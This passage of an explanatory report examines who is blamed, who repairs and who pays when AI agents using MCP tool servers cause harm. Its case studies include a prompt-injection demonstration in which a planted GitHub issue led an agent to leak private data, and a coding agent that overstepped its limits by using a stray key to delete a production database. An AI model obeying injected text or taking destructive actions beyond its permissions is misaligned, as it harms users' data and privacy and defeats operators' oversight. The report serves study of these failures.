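Without a central fix, the developers of individual products made their own repairs. OX Security published a table of ten affected products, including LiteLLM, which routes requests to different models, and the coding tool Windsurf. It marked three as patched (LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT), six as only reported, and Upsonic as having issued a warning. Some of the others may have been patched after OX published the table. The CVEs named these products rather than the protocol, which affects who appears to be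 at fault in the public record.

Both sides have a point, but about different repairs. A developer whose application accepts commands from strangers must fix that application, even if the kits become stricter. The kit maintainers control what happens when a developer doesn't think about the risk. They could make the restricted mode the default and let developers turn it off deliberately. That would preserve custom servers and leave the decision to someone who knows where the commands come from.

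A proposal published by Model Context Protocol would require host applications with one-click installation to show the user the exact command, warn of the danger and wait for approval before setting up a local server. Its stated reason is that developers may unknowingly create unsafe installation procedures if the specification has no explicit requirements. That is hard to reconcile with leaving everything to the application author. A consent screen would still not help with a web service where no user is present to read it, and the list of changes in the July 2026 revision includes no new restriction on the commands that STDIO can run.

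### Flaws that belong to one product

It was much clearer who had to fix the flaws that Alt Security disclosed in November. In the case described earlier, Amazon had written the tool server itself and did not need the protocol's maintainers to change anything.

Alt Security's co-founder, Noa Hen, told Matthews that the flaws came mainly from how developers had implemented MCP, not from the protocol itself. This doesn't contradict OX, because the two firms examined different weaknesses. Hen did not absolve the people behind the standard, but did not consider any one company at fault. Hen complained that the industry was adopting new standards before developing the practices and safeguards to go with them.

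Repairs took time even when a flaw had a clear owner. The five vulnerabilities that the firm had identified publicly had fixes, but many of the others did not. Alt Security used an AI testing tool to speed up its search, and one of its researchers described finding flaws within three days. Hen said that businesses were receiving more warnings than they could act on. As AI makes flaws easier to find, the number of people available to repair them becomes the bigger constraint. This strengthens the case for removing a recurring mistake in the kits where possible.

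### Can a victim sue the body that wrote the standard?

A duty to repair the protocol would have more force if its maintainers could be held liable for failing to do so. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets separate, lighter duties for organisations that steward open-source software. In the United States, liability depends mainly on general negligence law, where the leading cases don't involve software.

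The patient in *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996) contracted HIV from a transfusion in 1984. The association set standards for blood banks, and at the time it had not recommended an indirect screening test that might have excluded infected donors. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that the association owed him a duty of care even though it had never handled his blood, and upheld a jury's finding that it was partly responsible. The association had sought a leading role in blood safety, inspected and accredited blood banks, and greatly influenced how they and the state's regulators behaved.

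In *Meneely v. S.R. Smith* (2000), a diver was paralysed after using a board at a home swimming pool. A trade association had published a standard for matching diving boards to pools. It had learned of research showing that some dives could be dangerous even when the pool and board complied, but it did not change the standard. The Washington Court of Appeals upheld the association's liability, reasoning that it had voluntarily undertaken to make pools safer and that manufacturers had relied on it to do so carefully.

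Other courts have refused to go this far. In *Beasock v. Dioguardi Enterprises* (1985), a New York court rejected a claim against an association that published standard dimensions for tyres and wheel rims, because the association did not control the manufacturers that used them. The disagreement is largely about control. A standards body can usually argue that adoption is voluntary, to which a victim can usually reply that the whole industry follows the standard.

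A claimant against MCP's steward could draw some support from both *Snyder* and *Meneely*. The protocol dominates its field, its maintainers also supply the official kits, and OX's report gave Anthropic notice of the danger, much as research had given notice to the pool association. But the blood banks' association inspected its members, whereas developers can publish MCP servers without anyone's approval. The security policy also warns that STDIO is not a sandbox, which makes it harder for a developer to claim to have relied on the connection for protection. If the fault is in an official kit, which the maintainers distribute, a court might treat the claim as one about defective software and not need the standards cases.

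The type of loss may be the largest obstacle. *Snyder* and *Meneely* both involved severe physical injury, and the court in *Meneely* applied a rule about physical harm to people whom the defendant had voluntarily undertaken to protect. American courts are much less willing to award negligence damages for purely financial loss when the defendant had no contract with the person harmed. A patient injured because an agent changed a drug dose might therefore have an arguable case against a careless standards body. The hotel that lost two days of reservations would probably have to seek compensation from someone else, even if it could prove that the design caused the loss.

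## Who took the blame and the loss in real incidents?

In April 2026, a coding agent working for a software supplier deleted the database that held bookings for several car-rental businesses. Customers arrived to collect cars for which the businesses had no reservation, which left the businesses in much the same position as the hotel. Three cases from 2025 had different causes: a dishonest author wrote one tool server, a company made a mistake in another, and researchers misused a third whose parts all worked properly. The researchers' case was a demonstration with no victim, and the April deletion did not go through MCP.

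### A dishonest server author: postmark-mcp

Companies use Postmark to send automated emails such as invoices and password resets. Postmark had published the code for an MCP server on GitHub, but not on npm, the public registry from which JavaScript developers install packages. In September 2025 someone else put a copy on npm under the name postmark-mcp. Version 1.0.16 contained one added line, which sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to a particular address. The security firm Koi discovered the problem and linked the address to the package's developer. It called postmark-mcp the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

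The line was in the server's code, which the model never reads. The host application's main safeguard, a confirmation prompt, would not have caught it, because an employee who checked the prompt carefully would have seen the right recipient and text and approved the call.

The developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September (The Hacker News, 2025). That left little time for the tool to earn trust over fifteen clean versions before its developer turned on its users, as Koi describes. The timing matters for prevention because a firm can decline to send its email through a two-day-old package, but it can't foresee that a reliable supplier will turn dishonest. The firm could also have checked whether Postmark's website listed the package among its official tools. Postmark could have registered the name on npm first, though no company can do that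 in every registry.

Postmark denied any involvement and told users to remove the package. Koi blamed the developer, the lack of a security model in MCP, and users in general ("We did this to ourselves"). The developer did not answer Koi's questions but deleted the package from npm. This prevented new installations but left existing copies running. Each user had to remove the software and replace any passwords or keys sent by email. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) listed the package as malicious on 26 September, but Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package* (2025) records no CVE, so a firm that watched only the CVE catalogue could have missed the warning.

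The loss fell on the firms whose email the package copied and on the people they wrote to, who had not chosen the software. Nobody knows how many firms were affected. Koi guessed about 300, assuming that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in use, each by a different organisation. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total, and one firm may account for many of them. Neither account mentions compensation or a lawsuit, and an individual developer probably couldn't pay for much of the damage.

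### An honest vendor's mistake: Asana

Asana sells software for planning projects and assigning tasks. On 1 May 2025 it released its own tool server, which let chat applications search a company's Asana records. According to the security company UpGuard (2025), the server had a bug, apparently from the start, that could have shown users information from other organisations' accounts. Asana found the bug on 4 June, took the server offline and fixed the code. UpGuard found no indication that anyone had viewed another organisation's data, so TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* goes further than the evidence when it describes the tool as "leaking data for a month".

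Only Asana could have prevented this, because it wrote and ran the server and decided which accounts could read which records. Lyons (2025) reports UpGuard's advice that anyone using MCP should "enforce strict tenant isolation", which means keeping each customer's data separate. This is good advice for Asana, but a customer cannot enforce isolation on Asana's computers and can only choose not to connect to the server.

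Asana blamed its own implementation, not the protocol or the model. In its *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026), it told investors that the problem was "a flaw in the implementation of our Model Context Protocol feature", repeating what it had told them a year earlier.

Asana notified its customers on 16 June, twelve days after it found the bug. Until that day, its public status page, copied in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), listed maintenance as the reason for the interruption. UpGuard called Asana's transparency commendable, which seems generous.

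Customers also had to do part of the clean-up. Asana asked them to review the data they had obtained through the server and delete anything that belonged to someone else, so a company whose data had been exposed depended on other customers to delete it. Customers could request logs to check whether their data might have been exposed, and each had to reconnect manually after the server returned on 17 June.

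In its filing for the quarter to 31 July 2026, Asana reported no material pending legal proceedings. That does not rule out small claims or claims already settled. These customers were in a stronger position than most victims of a failed tool because they had a contract with a solvent company that admitted its mistake, but they may have had no loss they could prove.

### A hijacked agent and no faulty part: GitHub

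*GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration by the security firm Invariant Labs on its own test repositories. One was public, and the others were private and contained personal details about the test user. Anyone can post a bug report, called an issue, to a public GitHub repository, and the researchers posted one that contained instructions for an AI agent.

They then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop and connected to GitHub's official tool server, to look at the public repository's open issues. The model read the planted issue and followed its instructions. It read the private repositories and copied what it found into a proposed change to the public one. The disclosed details included the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

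DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* says everything was working as designed. It quotes the developer Simon Willison, who attributed the danger to combining access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these would stop the attack, but different parties control them. The user decides which repositories the agent may open, a stranger writes the issue containing the malicious instructions, and GitHub's server supplies the tool that publishes the result.

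Invariant Labs found no fault in GitHub's code and argued that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing its server. It recommended narrower permissions and a rule that an agent may use only one repository per session. The rule would work against this attack, but it would also block legitimate tasks that involve two repositories. Invariant Labs sold a product that enforces such rules, so it had a commercial reason to look for a solution outside GitHub's server. Claude Desktop, the host application, asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but the researchers pointed out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking.

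GitHub still made changes to its server. In August, GitHub (2025) announced that the server would check tool calls involving public repositories for exposed passwords and keys. This check would not have protected the test user's salary, which is not a password or key. In December, the server began removing hidden text from issues and proposed changes before the model reads them (GitHub, 2025), though instructions in visible text would still reach the model.

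The same update introduced a "lockdown mode", which withholds text written by people who lack permission to change a public repository's code. It comes much closer to stopping the attack, but users have to switch it on, and it also withholds the many useful bug reports those people write. DevClass had called an earlier proposal for such a filter "interesting but crude".

Lockdown mode then turned out to have a flaw of its own. According to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529*, a server with several users kept basing its trust checks on the first user's account, so the results could be wrong for everyone else. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644* advises updating to version 1.1.2. GitHub was plainly responsible for fixing this flaw. It also did much of the work to address the original weakness, although the researchers had found no fault in its code, and users still have to decide how much their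 agents may access.

### A deleted database and several explanations: PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its production database, the one its customers relied on, with the hosting company Railway. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, which ran in Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a separate test environment. When the agent met a problem with a credential, it tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a key, found one in an unrelated file and used it to send a deletion command directly to Railway's programming interface. The volume held the production database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds.

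The next morning, a Saturday, the rental businesses had customers at the counter and no record of bookings made in the previous three months. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

#### Whom they blamed

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. Cursor had advertised safeguards against destructive actions, and Railway's interface deleted a volume without asking for confirmation. PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses, and Crane wrote that the company had no warning that the key could also delete data. Crane put off the question of Anthropic's responsibility and did not count PocketOS's own handling of the key among the failures.

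Crane also asked the agent for an explanation and published the answer as a confession. The answer is weak evidence, because a language model can give convincing reasons for an action whether or not they caused it. The agent admitted breaking rules, including one against destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code. Deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the rule may have been too narrow to cover it.

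Railway's head of solutions, Abdelwahab, gave the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He wrote that the agent had decided on the deletion by itself and that Railway's interface had handled a valid request as it always did. The key carried the widest access Railway offers. Abdelwahab said narrower keys existed but conceded that Railway had not made the choice obvious. The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because Railway's customers could limit a key to one project or environment, but Abdelwahab describes no ordinary key that could manage only web addresses. Neither account includes a reply from Cursor.

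Outsiders paid more attention to PocketOS. Freedom of the Press Foundation blamed the deletion partly on a decision to give the agent access to production. Crane's account is slightly different, in that PocketOS had set the agent to work in the test environment and the agent got out on its own. But PocketOS had left the key where the agent could read it. A reply to sungkhum in the Railway customer forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* made the same criticism and added that keys with narrower permissions would be welcome.

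#### Who could have stopped it most cheaply

PocketOS could have stored the key elsewhere and kept a recent backup with another company. Cursor could have held the command until a person approved it. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website, but deletions through its programming interface took effect at once. The same delay there would have made the mistake harmless, and Railway added it within days. Like the seven-day delay in the billing example, this was a precaution that Railway could introduce once for all its customers.

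The delay also protects against human error. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), another Railway customer describes deleting the wrong volume through the same interface while trying to fix a fault on 13 April. The post mentions no AI agent. In a related thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told the customer that such deletions were immediate and permanent. The reply is undated, but it describes the old rule as current, so the employee probably wrote it before Railway changed the rule. If so, Railway already knew of the danger from an ordinary human error and made the change only after a case that attracted wide attention.

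Abdelwahab recommends Railway's MCP server as safer. Users sign in through a browser, choose which projects an agent may reach and keep no key on disk. That would have removed the key that caused the trouble in this case. But an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project, so Abdelwahab goes too far in writing that a fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". An agent that can run its own commands can also bypass the MCP server if it finds a more powerful key in a file.

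#### Who bore the loss

Railway recovered the data from off-site disaster backups, although Crane had believed every recent copy was gone. Tom's Hardware thought Railway appeared to admit some culpability, and reported that the two companies were now working together on Railway's tools. The recovery came too late to prevent Saturday's disruption to the rental businesses. Crane had contacted lawyers, but Crane, Abdelwahab and Tom's Hardware report no lawsuit or payment. As paying subscribers, the rental businesses could seek compensation from PocketOS first. Whether PocketOS could pass a claim on to Railway or Cursor would depend heavily on its contracts with them.

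### Repairs without compensation

| | postmark-mcp | Asana | GitHub | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Date** | September 2025 | May–June 2025 | May 2025 | April 2026 |
| **Type of case** | Real theft | Real exposure, no known misuse | Researchers' demonstration | Real deletion |
| **Ran over MCP?** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, direct call to Railway |
| **Where the failure lay** | Malicious line in the server | Bug in the vendor's own server | Untrusted text combined with broad permissions | Agent's choice, exposed key, instant deletion |
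| **Who could have stopped it** | Server author, firms that installed it, partly Postmark | Asana | User, host maker and GitHub, each in part | PocketOS, Cursor, Railway |
| **Whom the parties blamed** | Koi: the developer, MCP and users | Asana: its own code | Invariant Labs: the design of agent systems | Crane: Cursor and Railway. Railway: the agent and the broad key, with some fault of its own |
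| **Who made the repair** | Each user | Asana, with customers deleting stray data | GitHub, in part | Railway |
| **Who bore the loss** | Firms using it and their correspondents | Mainly customers, in checking and possible exposure | Nobody | PocketOS and the rental businesses |
| **Compensation or lawsuit reported** | None | None | Not applicable | None, though Crane contacted lawyers |

Asana, GitHub and Railway each changed software they controlled without anyone first settling who was legally at fault. This is an encouraging sign that a duty to repair could work. GitHub and Railway acted even though other parties had contributed to the failures. Where the person in control of the software was dishonest, each user had to make the repair individually.

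None of these accounts includes an example of a victim who was compensated, but that doesn't establish that victims went unpaid. Most of the accounts appeared within days or weeks of the incident, long before a court could have decided anything, and only Asana's filing came a year later. Companies also often settle such claims privately.

These four cases were chosen for their differences, so they cannot show which kind of failure is most common. Each also became public because somebody had a reason to publicise it. Koi and Invariant Labs sold protection against the dangers they described, and Crane wanted to warn other customers and put pressure on two suppliers. The public record also mixes harm with warnings of harm. For example, the AI Incident Database includes Invariant Labs' demonstration, which had no victim.

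Smaller losses are much less well documented. In the Railway forum post *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, the user johanstivenrengifo reported asking the "integrated" AI agent to look into a connection error. According to this unconfirmed account, the agent deleted the database and its disk, which held about 400 MB of production backups, and set up an empty replacement. If the user meant Railway's built-in assistant, the report conflicts with Abdelwahab's statement that the assistant holds every destructive operation for the user to review. The post received no public reply. The user later marked it as solved, which could mean that the data was recovered or that the user had given up.

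## How is a failure traced to one party?

Only Railway and the user hold the records that would confirm or refute the forum post about the deleted database, so nobody else can check it. When an agent uses tools through a protocol, the records of a single action may be spread across four or five organisations. Failure attribution means using those records to work out which party, component and step caused the harm.

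### The records and who holds them

Take the coding assistant that deleted a repository and cost a hotel two days of reservations. An investigator would want eight records.

| Record | What it would help to show | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction and the rest of the conversation | Whether anyone asked for the deletion | Host application, and the model provider if the model ran on its machines |
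| The model version | Which model made the choice | Host application or model provider |
| The tool descriptions as the model read them | Whether a description misled the model | Host application |
| The call and its inputs | Exactly what the agent requested | Host application and tool server |
| The credential | Whose authority the agent used, and how far it reached | Deploying organisation, tool server and the service that issued it |
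| The consent | Whether a person approved this call | Host application |
| The server version | Which code carried out the call | Server author if remote, deploying organisation if local |
| The result and the actual change | What happened to the repository | Tool server and the system behind it, with the host application holding a copy of the reply |

A server author can rewrite a tool description at any time, so the text investigators find may differ from the text the model read. According to Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026), a server now states how long its list of tools stays fresh, and a host application may use its saved copy for that long. Only the host application can preserve the exact wording the model read. It would also need to keep the descriptions from every other connected server, since any of them may have influenced the model.

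Consent records can be ambiguous too. An entry marked "approved" may mean that the employee read the prompt that afternoon, or that they clicked "Always Allow" a month earlier. When an agent uses a personal key, such as the one PocketOS left in a file, the record shows whose authority was used but not that an agent used it.

### What MCP requires the parties to keep

MCP doesn't impose a general duty to keep any of these records, and only recommends that host makers log tool use.

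The protocol has a Logging feature that lets a server send messages to the host application, but the host need not store them. The July 2026 revision deprecated this feature, so developers should stop relying on it. Local servers should instead write to their standard error output, and other servers should use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting records from many programs. An article published by the Agentic AI Foundation welcomes the change as MCP "narrowing its responsibilities". The AI Alliance, an industry group that promotes open AI development, notes that the old feature will keep working in every version of the specification published within a year.

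This is a reasonable decision for developers, who can use one logging system for all their software, but it does little to help an outsider such as the hotel. Under both arrangements, a server author can keep no log, or keep one and refuse to show it to anyone.

Another change in the same revision could make some logs harder to interpret. If the connection breaks before a result arrives, the host application must resend the request as a new one with a new number, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). Suppose a payment server had already charged a card when the connection failed. Its log might then show two valid requests and two charges, while the host application's log shows one failed attempt and one success. An investigator would have to work out that the customer had asked for only one payment.

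The server's reply may also be uninformative. In *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, Mehan (2026) sent faulty but harmless calls to ten servers and examined the 21 failures they returned. In 18 of them, the machine-readable part of the reply marked the call as failed. In the other three, only the text did, so a program that ignored the text would have recorded a success. The machine-readable part never gave a specific cause, though the text did in 19 cases. No reply indicated whether the call had changed anything or was safe to repeat.

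Ten of these failures came from requests for tools that did not exist, ten from bad input, and one from a request without the right credential. Mehan chose these errors because they were safe to provoke, so the numbers do not show how common each type is. A half-completed payment would be a much more important test, but nobody should run it on a stranger's server. The problem extends beyond these ten servers because the July 2026 specification has no standard field for the cause of an ordinary tool failure.

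Other researchers have begun to classify the faults in MCP software, using code repositories and practitioners' reports. Mehan also describes AgentCheck, a test system that introduces 12 types of MCP fault and records how five agents respond. An investigator can use such lists to decide what to look for, but not to establish which fault occurred in a particular case if the server's reply omitted it and nobody kept a log.

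### Connecting one company's log to another's

Even good logs are of limited use if nobody can match them. The best available way to do this is Trace Context, a standard from the web standards body W3C. When the employee asks for the old repository to be removed, the host application creates a long random number for the whole task and attaches it to each tool call, along with a shorter number for the individual step. The hosting service's tool server records its own work under the same long number and passes that number to any system it calls. Someone with all the logs can then arrange the steps as a tree, from the request down to the deletion.

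Some MCP development kits already passed tracing fields between programs before July 2026. The new revision documents the fields' names so that software from different companies can recognise them. According to Model Context Protocol, one trace can now run from the host application through the tool server to whatever that server calls.

The shared number links only the records that somebody chose to make. A server can ignore it, and a dishonest author can file a false entry under it. Tracing systems often omit the text of prompts and results to protect privacy, though an investigator may need it. Above all, the whole tree is visible only if every company sends its records to one place. A company can arrange that for its own systems, but two companies with no contract have little reason to do it, particularly after an accident for which either might have to pay.

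A deploying organisation can partly trace a failure on its own by sending its agents' calls through a gateway. Servers now reject any remote request in which the tool name in the header doesn't match the one in the body. The gateway's log should therefore be a reliable record of which tools the agents called, although it can't show what happened inside a server.

Even a complete technical trail would not settle who is legally responsible. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it that authority. They call this the "legal attribution gap" and propose a register tying every agent to an identified person or company. Such a register could help the hotel find the software firm, but it would be less useful for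 dividing the blame among the firm, the host maker and the server author.

### Can software find the step that went wrong?

Once the records are gathered, someone has to read them to find which agent caused the failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether a language model could do this. They collected 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents, each with its own role, worked on research questions. Three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, and the experts were initially unsure about 15–30% of their answers.

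The researchers tried giving a model the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time, and asking it repeatedly which half of the log contained the mistake. At best, these methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. On the longer logs, which came from a hand-designed system, no method identified the right step in more than 8.77% of cases.

Newer models do much better with no special method. Zheng, Wu and colleagues gave some of the same logs to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). On the hand-designed system, the model named the right agent in 82.14% of cases and the right step in 35.71%. Those percentages correspond to 23 and 10 cases out of 28, a small sample.

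*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the strongest results on all 184 failures, correctly identifying the responsible agent in 72.3% of them and the responsible step in 52.7%. Its program uses a language model to map which steps relied on information from earlier ones, then follows each suspicious step backwards to its source and forwards to its effects. In one example, a system had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. A browsing agent retrieved a correct table at step 12, another agent overlooked the tenth film in it at step 16, and the system gave the wrong total at step 19. The program correctly picked step 16. If the table had come from an outside tool server, this record would have shown that the server's author was not at fault.

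Failures in long tasks are considerably harder to trace. In the 1,140 failures in *LongRCA Bench* (2026), the original mistake comes a median of 48 steps before the end. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) compared nine methods on these failures. The best, which was the paper's own, found the exact step in 23.6% of cases and came within five steps in 36.2%.

The highest scores come from artificial failures, which researchers make by inserting a known error into an agent's work. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the right step 91.42% of the time on one such collection. On the two halves of Zhang's dataset, where the errors arose naturally, the same method scored 45.43% and 33.33%.

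Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) saw a similar drop in *RecordRoute*. Their program still found 86.75% of the inserted errors after they removed the task and masked the words that carried the content, which suggests that it may have learned how inserted errors tend to look. That would not help with a real accident. On types of agent system that were not in its training data, the program found 49.03% of the errors, while a rule that always blamed the last step found 49.38%. An unplanned combination of tools from several authors is closer to this test than to the one with the high scores.

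| Failures tested | Source of the result | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 184 natural failures, in 2025 | Zhang and colleagues | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| The same 184, in 2026 | Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| 1,140 long failures | Luo and colleagues | 52.3% | 23.6% |
| 6,257 failures with inserted errors | Duan and colleagues | 85.1% | 88.5% |

Better records can help as much as a better method. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failures and recorded what each component received as well as what it produced. Their main method found the right step in 17% of cases from the outputs alone, and in 30% when it also had the inputs and a description of the system. The figure for the right agent rose from 54% to 66%. They also judged that at least 21% of Zhang's cases were impossible to attribute reliably from the outputs alone. A server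 author who has only the incoming call has even less information for tracing a failure.

Chen and colleagues raised the share of correctly identified steps slightly, to 33.3%, by correcting a suspected step and rerunning the system from there. Such a rerun is hard after an accident involving several companies, because the investigator would need the same model, the same server version and a copy of the data as it stood before the deletion.

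At these rates, an investigator can use a program to decide where to look first, but its output would be weak evidence against a company. A shortlist of steps is more realistic than a single answer. On 126 fairly short natural failures, the three steps that Duan and colleagues' program ranked highest included the marked step 77.78% of the time, compared with 34.6% for random choice.

### Why a cause is not yet a fault

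The benchmarks also differ in how they assign blame. When a log contains several mistakes and correcting any one of them would have saved the task, Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest. Chen and colleagues assign the failure to a later component if its job was to check the work and it missed the mistake. The two rules can therefore assign blame differently for the same log.

Three specialists independently marked 289 logs for *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026). In up to about 60% of cases, they disagreed about which steps had caused the failure. For example, one specialist might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept an attempt to solve the problem with code. The paper concludes that several answers can be valid and that earlier benchmarks made language models look worse than they were. That is a fair defence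 of the models, but it also means that a log may not be enough to identify a single defendant.

Some methods for tracing failures cannot identify a tool server as the cause. Jin and colleagues consider only the model's actions as possible causes, while Luo and colleagues count a tool's output as part of the step that called the tool. If a server returned a false result, either method would have to attribute the failure to an agent. An "agent" in this research is usually one component of a system with a single developer, so even identifying the right agent doesn't show which of several companies is responsible.

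The wrongly closed accounts show that a log can leave out most of the causes of a failure. The firm would have kept its 140 customers if the model had questioned the list, if either server author had defined "inactive" more clearly, or if the billing server had delayed the closures. In that sense, the model's decision, the unclear descriptions, and the lack of a delay were all causes, but the log records only the model's decision. The server authors wrote their descriptions months earlier, and a missing delay leaves no entry.

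Once the cause of a failure is known, assigning fault requires deciding what each party should have done. That depends on what the party knew, what it had promised, and how easily it could have taken precautions. A trace can provide some of these facts, such as whether the server author had received a warning, but the standard of conduct has to come from a contract or the law.

### Who appears in incident and vulnerability records?

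The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI, names the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties. Its editors work largely from press reports and public submissions, so these labels are not the findings of an investigation. An entry can also list the systems involved, so it might name a tool server. The server's author might appear as a developer, but the database has no separate role for tool servers or their authors. The label "developer" alone does not show whether a party built the model, the host application or the tool.

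CVE entries identify software more precisely, since each lists the affected product and usually its versions. A flaw in one tool server can have its own entry, as GitHub's lockdown-mode flaw does. But an entry can describe a weakness that has harmed nobody, and it doesn't establish who should compensate a victim.

The CVE catalogue can list a weakness in a shared design. CVE-2023-44487, for example, describes a weakness in HTTP/2, a standard for web traffic, that let attackers overload servers from many vendors. But such weaknesses are harder to list, because an organisation authorised to issue entries first has to accept that the design is vulnerable. MCP's maintainers did not accept this for STDIO, so someone who read only the CVEs from that dispute would see separate mistakes by separate developers.

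### Serious-incident reports in the EU

These catalogues depend mostly on voluntary reports. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act makes it compulsory to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, which include systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring or credit scoring, and the safety parts of regulated products. The AI Act provider, the party that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name, must report to the authority of the country where the incident occurred. A deploying organisation that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider first, and then the authority.

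A separate code of practice covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. Under the code, the model provider reports serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act itself requires these providers to report serious incidents without undue delay. The table gives the deadlines for a first report.

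| Type of incident | Article 73 | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

The reporting deadline runs from when the company learns of the incident under Article 73, and from when it learns that its model was involved under the code. Neither requires a full explanation before the first report. A provider under the AI Act must report as soon as it establishes a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the harm, and it may send an incomplete report first. Under the code, the company is expected to provide updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days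 after the incident is resolved.

Article 73 also protects some of the evidence. Before informing the authorities, the AI Act provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This duty doesn't extend to an independent server author, who could fix a remote server immediately and leave no copy of the version that failed. Other users might need the fix, so a sensible author would save the old version first.

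The model provider may not know about the incident. Even when the model runs on the provider's own machines, the provider may see it request a deletion without learning that a hotel lost its bookings as a result.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents occurred, where they affected the EU, and how the companies changed their practices in response. The request does not show that either company missed a deadline. But the same newsletter describes an open letter in which civil society groups complain that the strictest duties depend on what the companies declare about themselves, and urge the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

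Neither EU scheme gives the server author a reporting role of its own. A report under the code should include the chain of events and a root cause analysis, so a model provider might mention a tool server in one. A server author would have to report only if it also held one of the roles defined in the Act, for example by selling a high-risk system under its own name.

The hotel's lost reservations would probably not be reported to an EU authority under either scheme. A coding assistant used to tidy up old repositories is not normally a high-risk system, and two days of missed bookings are unlikely to count as serious harm to property. If every program worked as its developer intended, there might be no CVE either. The AI Incident Database could still list the case if the hotel found out an agent was involved and told someone.

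## What do contracts and terms of service assign?

The deletion of the repository involved five parties: the model provider, the host maker, the server author, the deploying organisation and the hotel. Usually only three or four of the ten possible pairs have written terms.

| Pair | What usually connects them |
|---|---|
| Model provider and host maker | The model provider's business terms |
| Host maker and deploying organisation | A subscription agreement |
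| Server author and deploying organisation | The author's customer terms if it sells a service, otherwise an open-source licence or nothing |
| Deploying organisation and hotel | A customer contract, if the firm itself sells the booking service |
| Model provider and deploying organisation | Nothing, unless the firm buys access to the model directly |
| Host maker and server author | Nothing, unless the host maker lists the server in its directory |
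| Model provider and server author | Nothing, unless the model provider runs such a directory |
| Hotel and the model provider, host maker or server author (three pairs) | Nothing |

The parties in this example have closer contractual ties than in many cases, because the firm is already a paying customer of the hosting service that wrote the tool server. If an employee had downloaded a volunteer's server instead, the only terms between the firm and the author would probably be those of an open-source licence.

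The lack of a contract between the model provider and the server author matters most when a model misreads a tool description. Each has a reason to blame the other, but neither can sue the other for breach of contract, because they made each other no promises about how clear the description would be or how correctly the model would read it.

### What model providers promise their customers

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic is not responsible for features that third parties offer through its services. The customer chooses them "in its sole discretion" and is responsible for all activity under its account. The customer must also evaluate whether the model's outputs suit its purpose before using them, and decide where a person should review them. The terms define outputs as what the service generates in response to inputs, which seems to include proposed tool calls.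 If so, the customer must evaluate every call its agent proposes, even if the agent makes 500 overnight.

In return, Anthropic promises to defend the customer only against third-party claims that the customer's paid use of the service infringes intellectual property. The promise does not cover a claim to the extent that it arises from combining the service with someone else's technology, and connecting an agent to an outside tool is such a combination.

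For most other losses, neither side owes the other more than the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, so a firm that pays $200 a month could recover at most $2,400. The terms also exclude indirect losses, including lost profits, business and data, which are the main losses a deleted database causes. As far as the law allows, these limits apply to negligence and strict product liability as well as breach of contract. For features still in testing, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* lower the cap to $1,000 or twelve months' fees, whichever is less, and remove the indemnity. Neither document has a version date.

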